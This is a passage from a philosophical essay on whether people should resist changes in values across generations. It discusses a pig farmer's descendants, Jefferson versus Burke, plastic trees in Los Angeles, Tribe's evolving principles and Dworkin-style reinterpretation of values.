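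Walter may also disagree with himself, admiring consistency on Sundays and loyalty at sausage time.

### What people would endorse and what they have endorsed

Suppose instead that Walter has never thought about what his great-grandchildren should be like. Somebody tells him that he would approve of their closing the farm if he spent a year studying pigs and hearing the arguments. He can reply that he has not spent the year and does not approve.

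The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in 1973 about John Rawls's appeal to an agreement people would reach under ideal conditions. Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. I can't make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that you would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anybody the way an actual one does.

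But the owner of the painting would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas Walter's ignorance is the reason he objects. If his objection would disappear once he understood how pigs live, it is weak by his own standards, since he does not want to rely on mistakes. This argument does not require pretending that he has consented.

This reply is good when we know what Walter would conclude. Usually we don't, and different ways of improving his thinking may lead to different conclusions. A propagandist could also tell him that he would agree if he were wiser. It therefore seems reasonable for Walter to keep objecting until he has seen the evidence, and for people who think it would change his mind to show it to him.

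### Whether disapproval permits resistance

Now suppose Walter disapproves of the change. His great-grandchildren will close the farm because everyone they admire has stopped eating pork, without ever having thought about pigs. This conflicts with his higher-order values as well as his first-order ones, so he has grounds to resist. It is less clear whether he may act on them. A father can be sure his grown daughter is marrying for a bad reason and still think he has no right to stop the wedding.

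People have argued about this in politics since the eighteenth century. Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, describe how Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine disagreed with Edmund Burke over whether one generation can fairly give later ones a constitution. Jefferson thought the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that long. Burke thought of society as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn, so he thought the living had no right to remake it as if it were theirs.

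Jefferson's rule would protect successors from their predecessors' mistakes but would also make them rebuild good institutions every 19 years. The political theorist Jörg Tremmel takes a middle position. According to the University of Tübingen's *Tremmel Research Highlights*, he concludes that very rigid constitutions are unjust to later generations and recommends commissions to review the constitution at fixed intervals. Each generation would then have a say without having to start again. Walter could do something similar by leaving the farm in a trust that his descendants may dissolve after a year's delay. The delay would give them time to think, which he fears they won't do, and would still leave the decision to them.

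Many people now hold respect for their successors' judgment as a higher-order value. For them, the converse argument fails for the same reason as the original one: disapproval of a change, like approval, is only one of the considerations that bear on whether to resist it.

That respect has limits. The Americans who ratified the Thirteenth Amendment in 1865 made it very difficult for their descendants to bring back slavery. Hardly anyone thinks they should have left the question open out of respect for those descendants, because anyone enslaved later would be a descendant too. Resistance is easier to justify when it protects somebody from the people whose values have changed. The slaveholders who dreaded racial equality had no such justification. Walter may claim to be protecting the farm's workers from losing their jobs, but his great-grandchildren could answer that they are protecting the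 pigs.

A generation influences its children whatever it does, so respecting successors' judgment also can't mean leaving them alone. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, argues that we can protect future people's autonomy without predicting what they will think a good life is, because we can work out what kinds of options they will need. On this view, respect may require people to preserve things their descendants may not want.

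### What we owe to people who will not share our values

The question of whether to resist a change in values arises only if later people's values matter to us in some way. Some philosophers have asked whether we owe anything to people whose values will be very different from ours.

In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), Martin Golding defined future generations as those with whom we cannot expect to share a common life, which excludes our children and grandchildren. He argued that we have obligations to future generations to the extent that they belong to our moral community, which they do only if our idea of a good life is relevant to them. In *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, Gaba quotes Golding's conclusion that this is more likely "the nearer the generations are to us". The obligations therefore weaken as values change.

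*Justice and Future Generations*, an essay on Rawls's theory, objects that Golding's account leads to an odd and undesirable relativism. For example, if what Walter owes his descendants depended on whether they shared his idea of a good life, he might owe clean water to great-grandchildren who kept pigs but not to those who gave them up. A generation could also reduce its obligations by raising its children to have strange values. Golding could answer that we are close enough to our children to owe them a better upbringing, but this would not help their remote descendants.

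The account is more plausible if a shared ideal can include higher-order values. Great-grandchildren who close the farm because they care about consistency reject Walter's view of pigs, but they share his view of how people should form their opinions. The political theorist Avner de-Shalit's theory allows for this. His *Future generations, obligations to* (1998) describes obligations based on a sense of community that extends into the future as perhaps the most plausible approach. Partridge (2001) explains in *Future Generations* that such a community needs moral similarity but not agreement. For example, Americans still argue about a constitution that its framers wrote in 1787 for themselves and their posterity. Americans today have amended it and interpret it differently, but they still share much of the framers' background. De-Shalit accepts that this background changes too, so that eventually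 it becomes doubtful whether remote generations belong to the same community.

In *The Incoherence of Intergenerational Justice* (1985), Terence Ball argued that concepts of justice change over time, so an act we consider just towards remote generations may not be just as they understand the word. A medieval lord who wanted to be just to the people of our century might have made sure that every village would have a lord to protect it and enough serfs to work his land. By his own standards, he would have treated us well. If our idea of justice looks as strange to people in the year 3000, it is unclear what we could be trying to achieve when we try to treat them justly.

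Daniel Callahan had already argued that, since we cannot know later generations' social ideal, we should assume that it "will not be all that dissimilar from our own", because we have no special reason to think otherwise. This is sensible advice for planning a reservoir that will last a century. Over longer periods we do have a reason to think otherwise, since moral outlooks have often changed a great deal. Gaba points out how differently Native Americans and industrial Europeans regarded nature, even though some of them lived at the same time.

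Gregory Kavka's reply depends less on similarity. He observes that future people will need food, air, space and fuel before they can satisfy most of their other desires, whatever those are. Partridge's *What Do We Owe Posterity?* (1981) likewise says that our descendants will need cropland and watersheds whatever their taste in music and poetry. The medieval lord could have known, without our concept of justice, that not poisoning the rivers would do us some good.

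Gaba doubts that such needs settle many real disputes. Everyone may prefer clean air to dirty air, but people differ over how much they would give up for it, and we can't tell how highly later people will rank it. He concludes that we have to judge our actions by the kind of life we ourselves want future people to have. This is close to premise 1, and Ball's argument does not rule it out. The lord went wrong because he wanted a bad thing for us, and he would have done better to question serfdom than to guess what we would think of it.

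Ball later argued that people who care about the future need not abandon their existing moral language. In *New Ethics for Old?* (2001), he opposes environmentalists who want to replace Western ideas of individual freedom and rights with an entirely different ethic. He thinks those ideas already contain some of what a responsible environmental ethic needs.

### People raised to prefer plastic trees

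In the early 1970s, a new culvert under a boulevard in Los Angeles left only 11 to 18 inches of soil on the median strip, too little for trees. County officials instead installed more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs, with factory-made leaves wired to plumbing pipes. Vandals tore some of them down, and the county stopped installing them.

In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?*, published in *Science* in 1973, Martin Krieger argued that people learn to want rare environments, partly from advertising, so public policy could teach them to want environments that are cheap to provide. He thought planners could do much more with plastic trees to give most people the feeling of experiencing nature.

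Suppose a city takes his advice. It replaces its real trees with plastic ones, and its schools teach children that real trees are dirty and drop branches on people. Thirty years later, nearly everyone prefers plastic trees and is glad to have grown up with them. The younger residents now approve of a change that the older ones disapproved of before it happened.

The older residents could not have decided what to do by respecting their successors' preferences, because those preferences did not exist when the city made its plan. Gaba quotes Christopher Stone's remark that the wants of future people are not an independent fact "like the distance to the moon", because we influence them by what we leave behind. The older residents could have raised children who liked real trees or children who liked plastic ones, and either group would probably have been satisfied.

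They might object that the city manufactured the preference. Krieger answers this well by pointing out that people also learned to love wilderness. A child whose parents take her camping every summer did not come to love forests by herself either. Westeren gives an example of how a value can survive a poor beginning. For a long time he believed that some tree stumps by the Thames near Oxford were the remains of poplars whose felling Gerard Manley Hopkins had mourned in a poem, but Hopkins's poplars had stood further upstream. By the time he learned this, Westeren had walked past the stumps many times, thinking about nature, and he would still have been sorry to lose them. A couple who first met under a plastic tree may value it in the same way.

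So the history of a preference does not make it worthless, but the child who camps still differs from the children of the city. The city's schools misled their pupils by telling them only what is bad about real trees. The camper can also compare forests with streets, which the city's children cannot do. And if she tires of forests she can move to a town, but people in a country without forests can't discover that they would have loved one. If the city had kept a wood nearby and taught its children honestly about both kinds of tree, the older residents would have had much less to complain about.

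The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks that even this misses the main point. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he argues that people whom we leave with a degraded environment will adapt to it and may not complain. Even if they have no grievance, he thinks something has gone badly wrong, because our duty is to the ideals we know to be good, and not necessarily to the people who would have lived by them. This explains why contented successors do not settle the matter. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that Joan could defend the family farm in the same way, by claiming a duty to an ideal that her descendants won't miss.

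### Principles that change with the people they bind

Laurence Tribe, a law professor, took the plastic trees in Los Angeles as the starting point for *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, first published in 1974. He thought they exposed a fault in environmental policy, which judged everything by how well it satisfied human wants. If suitable "education" left nobody with a want that real trees would serve better than plastic ones, a policy analyst would have nothing more to say in favour of real trees.

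Tribe points out that large environmental decisions help determine what people will want. An analyst who ignores this is trying to satisfy wants that the decision itself will help shape. Tribe also thinks that describing every value as a want changes the value. Someone may try to save a wilderness from strip mining because she feels an obligation to the animals there. To be heard in court, she has to talk about hikers' enjoyment or the recreation of future generations, which the court can compare with the price of coal. If she argues like this for long enough, she may come to think of her obligation as one more preference.

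Tribe rejects treating nature as sacred and leaving everything as it is, because that would also preserve present injustices. He thinks it would be as mistaken to condemn plastic trees just for being unnatural as to accept them just because people have come to like them. He argues that to be free is to choose what we shall want. To do this without losing our continuity over time, we need principles that we regard as binding "even as they evolve with our changing selves". He compares a society's development to movement along a spiral, where the rules for moving gradually change as the society moves. The society's framework for making choices must therefore include procedures for changing itself.

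It is hard to see how a principle can bind people if it changes along with them. Suppose a city has a principle of respecting living things, and its residents grow fond of plastic imitations. If the principle then changes to require respect only for the *appearance* of living things, it hasn't prevented anything. Korsgaard faced a similar problem with laws that people make for themselves and can repeal.

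Tribe's answer seems to be that some ways of changing a principle are better than others, and that the process matters for its own sake as well as for its results. He points out that people distinguish kicking a dog from tripping over it, and lynching an innocent man from wrongly convicting him after a fair trial. He also says a good process should aim to keep change always possible and to prevent any single species or idea from dominating forever. The second aim explains why he would let people sue on behalf of natural objects without showing that any human had lost something, and why he supports Stone's suggestion of appointing guardians for them. He hopes that people who recognize the rights of dogs will in time extend their sympathy further, though he admits that few would flinch at exterminating a colony of protozoa.

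These aims lead to a sensible verdict on the two cities. The artificial trees in Los Angeles stood where no real tree could grow, and they did not stop anybody from changing their mind. The imagined city cut down its trees and taught its children not to miss them, which made a later change of mind much less likely. But Tribe concedes that his approach offers very little guidance for deciding actual cases. It also doesn't help Walter decide what to do, because his great-grandchildren could start keeping pigs again whenever they liked.

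Tribe expects his framework to be replaced, so it is less likely than an unamendable clause to entrench a mistake. It is also less useful to someone who fears that her descendants will make one. She can insist that they follow the procedure, but if they follow it and still choose plastic trees, she can oppose that choice only with arguments.

### Value change as reinterpretation

So far Walter and his great-grandchildren have looked like two sides in a dispute. In *An Interpretation of Value Change*, Melnyk (2021) uses the debate over climate change and energy to suggest another way to see such cases. She compares two philosophers, Isaiah Berlin and Dworkin, neither of whom wrote explicitly about value change. Berlin held that there are many real values and that they often conflict, so choosing one can mean losing another. Melnyk reads him as implying that a change in values between generations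 is a conflict between them. Dworkin held that people who disagree about a value such as justice are usually offering rival interpretations of something they share. Melnyk thinks his approach lets us see value change as gradual, with people continually reinterpreting values that overlap and support one another.

In his best-known illustration, which comes from his work on law, Dworkin imagines several novelists writing a book together, one chapter each. Each has to fit the story so far and make the novel as good as possible. A later writer may reveal that a character's kindness in chapter two was really guilt. This changes what the earlier chapter means and may surprise its author, but it need not contradict anything already written.

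Suppose a coal miner in 1960 believes in fairness, which to him means that every household should be able to afford heating and that people who do dangerous work should get decent pay. His granddaughter also believes in fairness, but she thinks it forbids one generation to heat its houses at the expense of another, and she wants the mine to close. We could say that they are opponents because he valued cheap coal and she values a stable climate. We could also say that both are trying to work out what fairness requires, in which case she is continuing something he began, and he could recognize her question as legitimate even if he disliked her answer. Melnyk draws here on the philosopher Henry Shue's work on how equity should be understood in the climate debate.

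This reading also weakens Ball's doubt. If later people reach their idea of justice by reinterpreting ours, both generations can follow the connection between the two ideas, and we can try to be just to later people without knowing where the reinterpretation will lead. The doubt still applies to later people who have dropped our concept altogether, as most people in the West have dropped the duty to fight duels.

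Calling a change a reinterpretation does not show that it is good, or that earlier people would have approved of it. Chief Justice Taney also offered an interpretation of the Declaration of Independence. Dworkin would answer that an interpretation has to show the value in its best light as well as fit the past, and that Taney's failed to do so. That seems correct, but people need a view about what is best to make that judgment, and the generations may differ about what is best.

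Reinterpretation also doesn't remove the losses Berlin had in mind. Westeren notes that moving away from fossil fuels can quickly destroy a way of life in places that depend on coal. Even if the miner comes to agree with his granddaughter about what fairness requires, the town will still lose its pit, its band and most of its jobs, which were worth something on either interpretation. So he can fully accept the change in values and still have good reason to demand that the mine close slowly enough for his neighbours to find other work.
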